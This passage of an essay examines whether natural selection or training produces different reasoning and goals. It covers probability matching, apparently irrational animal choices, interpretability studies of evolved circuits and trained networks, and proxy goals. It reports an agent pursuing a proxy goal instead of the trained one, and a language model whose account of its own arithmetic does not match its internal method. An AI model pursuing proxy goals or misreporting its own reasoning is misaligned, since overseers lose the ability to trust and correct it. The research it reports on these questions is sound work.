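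Still, the cautious animal doesn't have to believe anything false. It might correctly put the risk at 5 percent and find that too high. Selection acts on whether the animal eats the berry, and an animal that overestimated the risk would also leave the berry alone.

### The Brennan-Lo model

Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, worked out which behavior would spread among individuals that do not reason. Each individual lives for one generation and chooses once between two actions, *a* and *b*. It chooses *a* with a fixed probability, which its offspring inherit. The whole population shares one environment, so *a* succeeds for everyone who chose it or for nobody.

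Suppose that in each generation *a* succeeds with probability 0.6, and that *b* succeeds exactly when *a* fails. Success leaves two offspring and failure leaves none. An individual that always chooses *a* expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 offspring. An individual that chooses *a* 60 percent of the time expects only 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04. Psychologists call this behavior probability matching, because the individual chooses each option as often as that option succeeds.

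A lineage that always chooses *a* dies out the first time *a* fails, even though that choice looks better. Its chance of surviving ten generations is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If it survives, one founder will have 1,024 descendants. The average over all cases is therefore about 6.2 descendants, although the lineage almost always ends with none.

A large lineage of matchers never faces this danger. Of 1,000 matchers, about 600 choose *a* and 400 choose *b*. The next generation has 1,200 members if *a* succeeds and 800 if *b* does. The table compares four lineages that each start with 1,000 members and go through ten generations, and *a* succeeds in six of them. The order of good and bad generations makes no difference, because the growth factors are multiplied.

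| Share choosing *a* | Expected offspring per individual | Growth factor if *a* succeeds | Growth factor if *b* succeeds | Members after ten generations | Long-run log growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.04 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1,223 | +0.02 |
| 90% | 1.16 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 54 | −0.29 |
| 100% | 1.20 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | extinct |

The last column gives the average natural logarithm of the growth factor. A lineage grows in the long run if this number is positive and shrinks if it is negative. The lineage that chooses *a* 90 percent of the time has more expected offspring than the matchers, but it shrinks because it grows by a factor of only 1.8 in good generations and loses four fifths of its members in bad ones.

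To see why 60 percent is the best share, let *p* be the probability that *a* succeeds and *f* the share of the lineage that chooses *a*. The lineage grows by a factor of 2*f* when *a* succeeds and 2(1 − *f*) when *b* does. Its average log growth is therefore

*g*(*f*) = log 2 + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*).

The slope of this curve is *p*/*f* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*). The slope is zero at the top of the curve, so *p*(1 − *f*) = (1 − *p*)*f*, which gives *f* = *p*. The curve bends downward everywhere, so this is its only peak. The number of offspring from each success doesn't affect the best share, because it only moves the whole curve up or down. Lo and Zhao, who extend the model to AI, show that the growth a lineage loses by using some other share is exactly the relative entropy between *p* and *f*, a standard information-theory measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.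 For the 90 percent lineage, this loss is 0.31 per generation.

The advantage of matching can take a long time to show. Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, simulated animals that nest either in a valley, which suits sunny weather but floods in rain, or on a plateau, where they breed only if it rains. The weather is sunny 75 percent of the time. A lineage that always nested in the valley grew from 10 members to nearly 16 million in 13 generations, and then rain killed all of them. The matchers had only 31,149 members at that point but reached 174 million by generation 25. The lineages seem to have had separate weather, since some shrank in generations when others grew, so the simulation did not compare them under the same conditions. But it does show that a strategy that eventually wipes out a lineage can succeed for a dozen generations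 first.

### Who is being irrational

The matching lineage follows the Kelly criterion, a gambling rule from a 1956 paper by John Kelly of Bell Labs. For example, a gambler might stake all their money on every race between two horses, at odds that double a winning bet. If one horse wins 60 percent of the time, the money grows fastest in the long run with 60 percent on that horse and 40 percent on the other. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that fast long-run growth is the right aim only for people who value money in one particular way. Brennan and Lo reply that the rule has a stronger justification in biology, where it doesn't depend on valuing growth, because any lineage that grows more slowly ends up as a negligible share of the population.

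So the individuals that choose *b* seem to be making a mistake, while the lineage as a whole behaves like a consistent investor. Some biologists have described such individuals as altruists who give up offspring for the good of the group. But whether they give up anything depends on how one measures fitness. Brennan and Lo mention that Alan Grafen proposed a different measure, and one such measure is an individual's expected share of the next generation. In a population of matchers, an individual that chooses *a* has a 0.6 probability of having two offspring, and when it does, the population grows by a factor of 1.2. Its expected relative success is therefore 0.6 × 2/1.2, which is 1. For an individual that chooses *b*, it is 0.4 × 2/0.8, which is also 1. By this measure both choices are equally good, so neither is irrational. However, the measure depends on what everyone else is doing, which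 an animal can't know, so it is hard to believe that any animal chooses by calculating it.

Either way, the model is poor evidence that selection would produce a different logic. Its individuals have no beliefs and draw no conclusions. Brennan and Lo point out that these individuals don't even need nervous systems. Only how often they choose each option evolves, and ordinary probability theory fully explains why selection favours a particular frequency.

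### When matching stops paying

Matching is best only if members of the population share the same risks. If each individual has its own environment, a large lineage that always chooses *a* grows by a factor of about 1.2 each generation, since roughly 60 percent of its members succeed each time. Selection then favors the choice that is best for the individual. Brennan and Lo calculate that after 50 generations this lineage would be about 3,325 times as large as a population of matchers that shared its risks. Wild software would probably share a good deal of risk, because a single security update can remove every copy that relies on the same flaw.

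Exact matching also requires that failure leave no offspring or almost none. If failure leaves one offspring, the best share for *a* under Brennan and Lo's general formula is 80 percent. If it leaves 1.5 on average, always choosing *a* is best.

Selection can favor thinking when useful information is available. Suppose that a change in the wind reveals which action will succeed, but that growing a brain able to notice it leaves an animal with fewer offspring. In the 60/40 example, a lineage with such brains would outgrow the matchers as long as growing them reduced its offspring by less than about 49 percent. Brennan and Lo (2012) define intelligence as any correlation between behavior and reproductive success, and they argue that reproductive losses of this kind limit how much of it evolves. The same kind of model can produce an apparent mistake or textbook reasoning, depending on the environment.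 Lo and Zhang (2021) found that in some uncertain environments, selection among mindless individuals leads to behavior that follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

Probability matching does occur in the laboratory. People who have to guess the flips of a biased coin often guess heads about as frequently as it comes up. If the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, a matcher is right 52 percent of the time, while someone who always guesses heads is right 60 percent of the time. Brennan and Lo cite similar results for ants, bees, fish and pigeons, and infer that the behavior is ancient. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (2022) offers a rival explanation, that people match because they are looking for a pattern in the flips. Truly random sequences are rare in everyday life. This seems the better explanation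 for humans because it also predicts that people who match when there is no pattern will do better than others when there is one, and they do. Human matching may therefore be a by-product of curiosity rather than an inherited response to ancient floods.

### Choices that look inconsistent

Theories of rational choice usually require preferences to be transitive, so anyone who prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* should prefer *A* to *C*. They also require that adding an option should not change how someone chooses between the others. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) showed in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* that an animal can break both rules while getting food at the fastest possible rate. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, this result requires that the options available now are a sign of what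 will be available soon, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle from the others.

In a simple example, a bird has 12 minutes to feed before dark. Food *A* takes 12 minutes to eat and gives 12 units of energy, *B* takes 3 minutes and gives 5, and *C* takes 6 minutes and gives 11. *A* and *C* disappear unless the bird takes them at once. *B*, if it is there at all, stays all evening.

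- Offered *A* and *B*, the bird should take *B*, because four helpings give 20 units and *A* gives only 12.
- Offered *B* and *C*, it should take *C* and then *B* twice, for a total of 21.
- Offered *A* and *C*, it should take *A*, because *C* gives 11 and then there is nothing left to eat.

The bird prefers *A* to *C*, *C* to *B*, and *B* to *A*. If *B* is added to the choice between *A* and *C*, the bird switches from *A* to *C*, although it never takes *B* first.

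The economist Herbert Gintis said in *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (Nature News, 2014) that the result was not anomalous, because there are really more than three options. He is right about the bird, since "*C* and then nothing" is a different meal from "*C* and then *B* twice", and the bird consistently ranks whole evenings by their energy (21, 20, 12, 11). The bird appears irrational only to someone who labels its options by the first item. The result is still useful to a biologist, who can't see how an animal classifies its options and might otherwise call a good decision a mistake.

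Other odd choices do leave the animal worse off, at least in the laboratory. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, let starlings choose between two options that delivered food with different probabilities after a delay. When the less generous option immediately signalled whether food was coming, the birds strongly preferred it, even though they couldn't use the information. In the wild such information is valuable, because a predator that knows its prey will escape can give up the chase and look for something else. The starlings were following a rule that works in the wild but didn't work in the experiment. Houston, McNamara and Steer, in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, give two main explanations of animals' apparently bad decisions. One is that they are side effects of rules that usually work well,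 and the other is that the researchers were wrong about which decision was best.

The strongest candidate for real inconsistency comes from the worm *C. elegans*. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, worms preferred the first of three smells to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first. The researchers traced this circle to interactions between smells within single sensory neurons, and no hidden fourth option seems to explain it. But they found such a robust circle only by adjusting the doses, and *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that the same species chooses food as consistently as economic theory requires. The circle looks like a flaw in a simple nervous system that selection put little pressure on, rather than a different standard of consistency.

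### Whether fitness beats truth

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, argues that selection does not even favor seeing the world as it is. Hoffman and Singh (2012) observe that a thing's value to an animal depends on the animal, its condition and what it is doing, as well as on the thing itself. In their simulations, creatures whose senses were tuned to this value usually beat those with senses tuned to the truth.

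Suppose that pools of water have salt levels from 1 to 4, all equally common. Levels 2 and 3 are worth ten points to an animal, while 1 and 4 are worth nothing. The animal chooses between two random pools, and its senses can tell apart only two kinds. One species distinguishes low salt (1 and 2) from high salt (3 and 4). Half of each group is worthless, so it averages 5 points. Another species has one sensation for levels 2 and 3 and another for levels 1 and 4, so it can't tell too little salt from too much. But it gets ten points unless both pools are bad, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 7.5.

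This advantage depends on the animal's needs staying the same. If levels 3 and 4 are worth ten points on hot days and the other levels are worth nothing, the first species averages 7.5 points and the second averages 5. An animal with many changing needs has more use for senses that track the salt itself.

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021) formalizes the simulation results in a theorem showing that a strategy that maximizes expected payoff does consistently better than one that first estimates the true state of the world. The losing strategy picks the single most probable state and acts as if it were certain, while the winning strategy weighs every possible state by its probability. If a mushroom has a 40 percent chance of being delicious and two 30 percent chances of being deadly in different ways, the losing strategy eats it and the winning one doesn't. The winning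 strategy does better because it uses more accurate information about the world, so the theorem is weak evidence that evolution hides reality from us.

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen has objected that Hoffman and his colleagues misunderstand representation, that they in fact argue for accurate perception of fitness payoffs, and that nobody can judge a perception true or false before saying what it represents. Hoffman listed these objections in a reply published by Leiter (2019), in *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception*, and said that he and his colleagues had answered all three in a 2015 article. The last objection has force at least against the salt example, because the second species is mistaken if its sensation means "much salt" but accurate if it means "worth drinking".

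Hoffman's favorite real case is the Australian jewel beetle. Shermer explains in *Perception Deception* that males mount discarded beer bottles until they die, because the bottles are large, brown, shiny and dimpled, as females are. The males' shortcut worked as long as nearly everything that looked like that was a female. Their mistake is a failed induction of the kind Quine had in mind, and it shows that selection had not prepared them for bottles. Hoffman limits his claim to perception and allows that selection may favor some elementary logic and arithmetic, since an animal gains from knowing that two bites of an apple are more than one.

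### Cooper's claim that logic is a branch of biology

In *The Evolution of Reason* (2001), William Cooper argued that evolution produced not only our ability to reason but also the laws of logic. "Evolution is the law giver," he wrote in a passage quoted in Miller's *Logic as the Outcome of an Evolutionary Process* (2009). Explaining how birds fly requires the laws of aerodynamics as well as a theory of how wings evolved, but Cooper thought the theory of evolution was enough to explain reasoning.

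Cooper's argument reduces one subject to another in four steps. He starts with animals that may or may not have a shell and that either dig or run when a predator finds them. A biologist can multiply the chances along each path to find which type will spread. A smuggler choosing between a speedboat and a dinghy, and between bluffing and fleeing if the coastguard comes, can do the same calculation, so Cooper derives decision theory from biology. He then derives probability from decision theory, using the statistician Leonard Savage's theorem that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if they had assigned probabilities to events. Next, he derives deduction from probability, on the grounds that a conclusion follows from premises if making the premises probable enough makes the conclusion as probable as one likes. Finally, he derives mathematics from logic.

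David Miller, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, cautiously accepted the step from decisions to probability but rejected the other three. The step from probability to deduction looks circular, because the usual axioms of probability already assume the basic laws of logic, for instance by giving logically equivalent sentences the same probability. Deriving mathematics takes extra assumptions that are not laws of logic, such as the existence of infinitely many things. Miller objects mainly to the first step, which requires people to have evolved a general method of estimating probabilities and maximizing expected fitness. Cooper admits that this would hardly seem possible if it hadn't already happened. Miller denies that it happened and thinks people make decisions by trial and error, using logic to find their mistakes.

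The objection about circularity seems the most damaging, since it would stand even if Cooper were right about how people decide. But Cooper also held that some acceptable evolutionary models lead to logics that are "significantly nonclassical". If true, this would be the best support for Dyson's doubt about logic. In a 1989 article he had pointed out that it can be adaptive to bet on one event while knowing that another is more probable, which is what matchers do when they choose *b*.

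This is a problem for the textbook theory of individual choice, but it doesn't show that different conclusions follow from the same premises. The proof that matching is best uses only classical logic and ordinary algebra. Arithmetic determines which behaviours survive in the Brennan-Lo model, much as aerodynamics determines which wings work. Cooper could reply that people trust arithmetic only because selection gave them brains that do. That may well explain the trust, but the lineage that always chooses *a* dies out because any number multiplied by zero is zero, which was true before there were brains.

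## How evolved and trained systems solve problems inside

Because selection and training depend on a system's results, researchers have had to examine the insides of evolved circuits and trained networks to see whether an engineer would recognize the designs. Nobody has a capable wild AI to examine, so this evidence comes from systems that people bred or trained.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

The best-known evolved design is a small electronic circuit described in Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). Thompson used an evolutionary program to design a circuit that tells a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Its output had to settle at five volts for one tone and at zero for the other. This would be easy with a clock or timing components, but Thompson allowed neither. Each part of the chip reacts within a few nanoseconds, so the circuit had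 to measure intervals tens of thousands of times longer, which many people thought was impossible.

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, which software can rewire. Thompson used 100 cells in one corner of it. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell computed and which neighbors it connected to. The program started with fifty random strings. It loaded each one into the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones, and scored the string by how much the chip's average output voltage differed between them. Higher-scoring strings left more offspring, each with two or three random mutations.

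The best of the first fifty circuits put out five volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. Some later circuits produced voltages that Thompson said "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last faults disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped the program at generation 5,000, after two or three weeks.

To find out which cells the final circuit needed, Thompson held cells at a constant value and checked whether the circuit still worked. It needed only 32 of the 100. Some of those 32 had no path of connections through which they could affect the output. Holding one of them constant badly damaged the circuit's performance, even though no other cell used the result of its computation. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic fields, but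 he didn't establish which.

A logic diagram of this circuit would therefore leave out part of how it works. The manufacturer built the cells to switch cleanly between 0 and 1, but in the evolved circuit their voltages varied continuously, so it was closer to Dyson's analog computing than to a digital program.

This way of working made the circuit less reliable. It performed perfectly over the ten-degree temperature range it evolved in, but when Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output flickered on one of the tones. Loading the best circuit into a different part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7 percent. Another member of the final population did almost perfectly there, and a hundred more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

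An engineer avoids such problems by dividing a design into parts and limiting how the parts can affect each other. This leaves some of the silicon's capabilities unused, but the design works on every chip of the same type. Thompson's program scored circuits on only one patch of one chip, so a circuit could depend on the peculiarities of that patch without lowering its score. Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures, which would have lowered the scores of circuits with that dependence.

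### How networks learned to add

Neural networks run on ordinary digital hardware and can't exploit stray electromagnetic fields in this way, but their methods can still be unexpected. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, had learned to do modular addition. The task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, so the answer is 37. The network used trigonometry, whereas a programmer would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum was 113 or more.

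This works like adding angles on a dial with 113 equally spaced marks, each about 3.19 degrees from the next. The number 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3 degrees. The two angles add up to 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the position of 37. A full turn ends where it started, so there is no need to subtract 113.

The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine. It combines them with identities that many people learn at school, such as

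cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

It then computes, for every possible answer, the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the angle of the sum. The cosine is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.

With only one dial, the right answer would score 1 and the mark next to it 0.998, a very small margin. The network therefore uses five dials. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14 marks around the first dial, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks around the others. An answer that is wrong by 8 looks nearly right on the first dial, because 8 × 14 is 112, one mark short of a full turn. But if all five dials count equally, that answer scores about 1.4 in total, compared with 5 for the right answer.

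Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the computation. Without the five dials, which they call key frequencies, the network did no better than chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, it did slightly better than the intact network.

The network trained on 30 percent of the possible pairs and soon memorized them, while still failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right, a late jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the trigonometric method had been developing gradually before the jump, alongside the memorized answers. The jump came when weight decay, which keeps shrinking a network's weights during training, removed the memorized answers. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar pressure never made the jump.

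No engineer would choose this method for adding two numbers, but an engineer can follow it, prove that it works and run it on any computer. The method isn't unique to one network, as *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found trigonometric identities at work in an image-generating model that had learned the same task from pictures. However, different training settings lead to different circuits for the same sum, according to earlier research described in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

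Large language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses parallel paths. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

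When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is the method taught at school, but they found a different one inside the model. The model probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and separately learned to add because getting sums right helped it predict other texts. So a trained system's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence of how it reasons, even if nothing in its training rewarded deception.

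### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) cite Claude's estimate as an example of a wider problem. They suspect that ordinary training tends to produce what they call fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network learns the same rule several times in disconnected pieces. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, such as when changing the hair color in a generated picture also changes the leaves in the background.

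The addition study only partly supports them. Lindsey and colleagues also found the model using the same last-digit step where nobody had asked for a sum, for instance when it worked out the year of a journal article from the volume number. A fractured network should lack this kind of reuse.

The main evidence in Kumar and colleagues' paper comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents of the next generation. There was no set target, so someone breeding an egg might notice a teapot and pursue that instead. Each image came from a small neural network that took a pixel's position and returned its color. Every neuron in the network also has a value at each pixel, so researchers can display what it computes as a picture.

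One of the bred images was a skull. Kumar and colleagues randomized the weights of the network that drew it, then used gradient descent to train it to draw the same skull. The two images looked identical, but the networks differed greatly inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures formed a patchwork, and the two sides of the face didn't match until the final layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network distorted the face.

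These small networks each draw one picture, so the result may not carry over to language models. A language model meets the same rule in many examples, which should make it more efficient to learn the rule once. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They found that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese, whereas GPT-4 got both right. They note that right answers don't prove that the model has unified its rules, since the network trained to draw the skull also gets every pixel right.

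There is direct evidence that transformers can represent independent processes separately. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained transformers on sequences generated jointly by several independent processes. A network could track all the combinations at once, which in one case takes 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which takes 10. The paper argues that transformers are biased toward the compact form, and it found similar results in larger models that had room to track all the combinations.

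Disorder inside a network seems to matter most when someone trains it further. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) took bred and trained networks that drew the same images and trained them further on only part of each image. With the skull, they taught each network to open the mouth and then close it, thirty times. The bred network kept the rest of the face intact, while the trained network's face decayed and picked up patches of false color. The advantage disappeared when they tried to paint an arbitrary X on one side of the skull, which broke the symmetry the bred network relied on.

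That experiment also showed that gradient descent doesn't have to produce a patchwork. Lehman and Stanley trained new networks with an extra penalty that pushed them to organize the image as the bred network did, and these forgot less than ordinary trained networks. But this method requires a well-organized network to copy. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) tries to avoid that requirement by learning from Picbreeder networks what orderly patterns of activity look like in general, then rewarding such patterns during training.

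### Whether single neurons make sense

For several years, most researchers who study the insides of neural networks thought single neurons were poor units of analysis. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In a 2023 project, OpenAI researchers could explain only about 1.7 percent of the neurons in a language model, even by their most generous measure.

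In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this picture was mostly wrong. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, examined neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counted each direction separately. The essay estimates that about 90 percent of these directions have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

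Many of the apparent mixtures make sense given how they developed. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The end result looks arbitrary, but each step was a small extension of the one before. Cammarata also retrained an old image network that had been a standard example of muddled neurons. With ordinary improvements to its architecture and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. According to the essay, these percentages depend on what one counts as a single job, and the audits behind the 90 percent figure are preliminary.

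*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in a fellowship program at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons do to a model's output. It found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model, which pushes the model towards the word "John", became active both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. Making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but most of those neurons stood for something related to the fact.

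A network of readable neurons is still unreadable if too many of them are active at once. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons another Qwen model needs at any moment. The model consists partly of "expert" subnetworks, only a few of which run at a time. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the running experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

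*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same limit of 2.9 percent to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent from the smallest model to the largest, while the number needed for each token (a word or part of a word) rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can read 286,000 neuron descriptions to find out why a model chose a word. The group hadn't yet tested the 90 percent estimate.

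Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that only about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes its verbs agree with their subjects. Other parts of the network may still pack concepts together. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this in the residual stream, which carries information between layers and where there is more need to save space.

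Clean neurons and fractured rules can exist in the same network. Kumar and colleagues describe a transformer that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. One of the rules that researchers found inside it applies if the square A4 was just played and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it updates the owners of three particular squares. This rule is easy to read, but the network has a large collection of such rules where a person would have one rule for capturing pieces, and reading them all would not reveal the game's simple principle. Cammarata's estimate is about whether a network's parts make sense, while the Picbreeder comparison is mainly about whether a network learns each thing once. There is now fairly strong evidence that the parts make sense, but whether large models learn each thing once is still an open question.

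### What makes a found solution legible

The skull networks probably differ in tidiness because of whether the search had a fixed target, rather than whether it used evolution or gradient descent. Thompson's circuit shows that evolution can also produce messy designs, and Picbreeder provides a better example. Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley (2011) used the evolutionary algorithm behind the website to evolve networks towards Picbreeder images as fixed targets, with no people choosing. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals.

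Picbreeder was an open-ended search, which keeps producing new forms with no final target. In the ancestry of its skull image, symmetry appeared long before anything looked like a face, and the later images inherited it. Nothing in a search aimed directly at the skull favors finding symmetry first. Human taste, which would not guide the evolution of wild AI, must have helped too, because people like symmetrical images and tend to keep breeding from images whose offspring vary in interesting ways.

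Some pressures favor orderly designs even when no designer prefers them. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simple logic circuits. With a fixed goal, the circuits came out tangled. Kashtan and Alon then switched every 20 generations between two goals that combined the same smaller problems in different ways. Under these changing goals, the circuits evolved modules, separate parts that each handled one of the smaller problems. This let them adapt quickly after each switch, with only a few changes instead of the redesign a tangled circuit would need.

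Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson (2013) found another such pressure in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*. Their networks had to recognize patterns on the left and right halves of a tiny artificial retina. Selection for performance alone produced tangled networks. When selection also penalized connections, the networks evolved separate modules for the two halves. Lehman and Stanley's results fit with this, since adding spare neurons to a bred network made it forget more during further training. Thompson's program had neither pressure, because the goal never changed and connections weren't penalized. Thompson wasn't surprised that the circuit had no modules.

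Wild programs competing for memory and processor time in a changing environment would face both pressures. They might well be more modular than Thompson's circuit, though this is a guess based on small experiments. Isolating a module is also easier than understanding it, and nothing in these experiments favored modules that match human concepts.

Whether a solution looks orderly also depends on how researchers analyze it. After Nanda and colleagues explained modular addition, other researchers looked for similar dials in networks that had learned modular multiplication, and found a mix of all frequencies. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, showed that they had put the numbers in the wrong order. Every number from 1 to 112 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 113, and multiplying two powers of 3 means adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 243,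 which leaves a remainder of 17. Ordering the numbers by exponent showed that the network had learned to multiply by adding exponents on dials.

None of the network's 512 neurons kept to a single frequency when the numbers were in their usual order, but 496 did when the same network was analyzed with the numbers sorted by exponent. Researchers may therefore fail to find order because they are using the wrong tool. Kumar and colleagues checked for this in the trained skull network by looking at its activity along different mathematical axes and changing its weights in random directions. It still looked disorganized, which makes it more likely that the disorder is real.

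## How selection and training give rise to goals

Selection and training act on what a system does, so they can't separate two systems that behave alike for different reasons. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a game-playing agent by rewarding it for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still got over obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

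A goal here is an outcome that a system tends to bring about from many different starting points, whether or not it has feelings about it. The agent's goal was to reach the right-hand end. This was a proxy goal, meaning one that went along with success in training but was not the same as that success. An agent with the goal of getting the coin would have scored just as well in training, so the scores did not favor either goal. Whether wild AI would want different things, as Dyson suggests, depends on how often proxy goals arise and how far they differ from success in training.

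### Sugar and contraception

The usual biological example is people's taste for sugar. Sweetness in wild food was a good sign of energy, so early humans who enjoyed it ate better and left more descendants, even though they knew nothing about calories. The same taste now leads people to consume soft drinks that damage their health and artificial sweeteners that provide almost no energy.

Contraception is a clearer example of the gap between the proxy and fitness. Natural selection gave people a desire for sex and a tendency to love the children that resulted, and for most of history this was enough to produce descendants. It did not give them a general desire to have as many descendants as possible. Few men compete to donate sperm, and in the United Nations' 2024 estimates more than half of all countries had fewer than 2.1 births per woman, roughly the number needed to keep a population steady.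 People who use contraception can understand that natural selection favored leaving more descendants, but most of them don't have that goal themselves.

Jacob Cannell objected in "Evolution Solved Alignment" (2023) that humans are an enormous success by evolution's measure, since there are billions of them. He is right about the result so far. But the population grew mainly because people got better at keeping children alive, and birth rates fell once people could choose how many children to have. Selection on people also continues, so if a strong wish for children is partly heritable, it should become more common over the generations. Selection would correct a wild AI population's goals in the same way, whereas a trained model keeps its proxy goals after training ends unless someone trains it again.

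### Why a proxy can be the better design

Natural selection gave animals goals such as eating what tastes good, which guide their choices better than caring about descendants directly would. A bird can't work out how eating a berry will affect the number of its grandchildren, and by the time they hatch it is too late to learn from the choice. A pleasant taste gives the bird something to learn from within seconds.

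Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Singh and colleagues separated the reward, which the agent learns from, from fitness, which measures how well its whole life went. Their optimal-reward problem is to find the reward that leads a given agent to the highest fitness on average:

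*r*\* = the reward *r* that maximizes E[*F*(*h*)].

Here *h* is the life the agent leads when it learns from *r* in a randomly chosen environment, *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over environments and chance events. Fitness is one of the candidate rewards, so the best reward does at least as well as fitness. It can do much better if the agent has a short life, poor senses or an inaccurate model of the world.

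In one experiment, a simulated bird lived for 10,000 time steps in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the bird could see it only when it got there. Each time the bird ate a worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness was the number of worms eaten. The bird planned its moves using a model of the grid that it built from experience, but the model did not include where the bird had recently looked.

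| What the bird found rewarding | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only, which is the same as fitness | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Mainly doing things it hadn't done recently, and eating a little | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating got stuck, because its model predicted food where it had found food before. The best reward also favored novelty. It gave about 0.89 for an action the bird had last taken in the same place ten steps earlier, about six times the 0.147 it gave for eating a worm. The bird with this reward ate nearly 400 times as many worms as the one rewarded only for eating.

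Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who reached a similar conclusion about human desires. In their analysis, an agent that fully understood the world would do strictly better if it cared only about how many descendants it had. Without that understanding, it does better if it also values things like eating and sex. So proxy goals help learners with limited understanding, but lose their advantage as the learner comes to understand its situation. For a very capable AI, selection might therefore favor the goal of doing well by whatever measure determines which systems survive.

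### Creatures with inherited tastes

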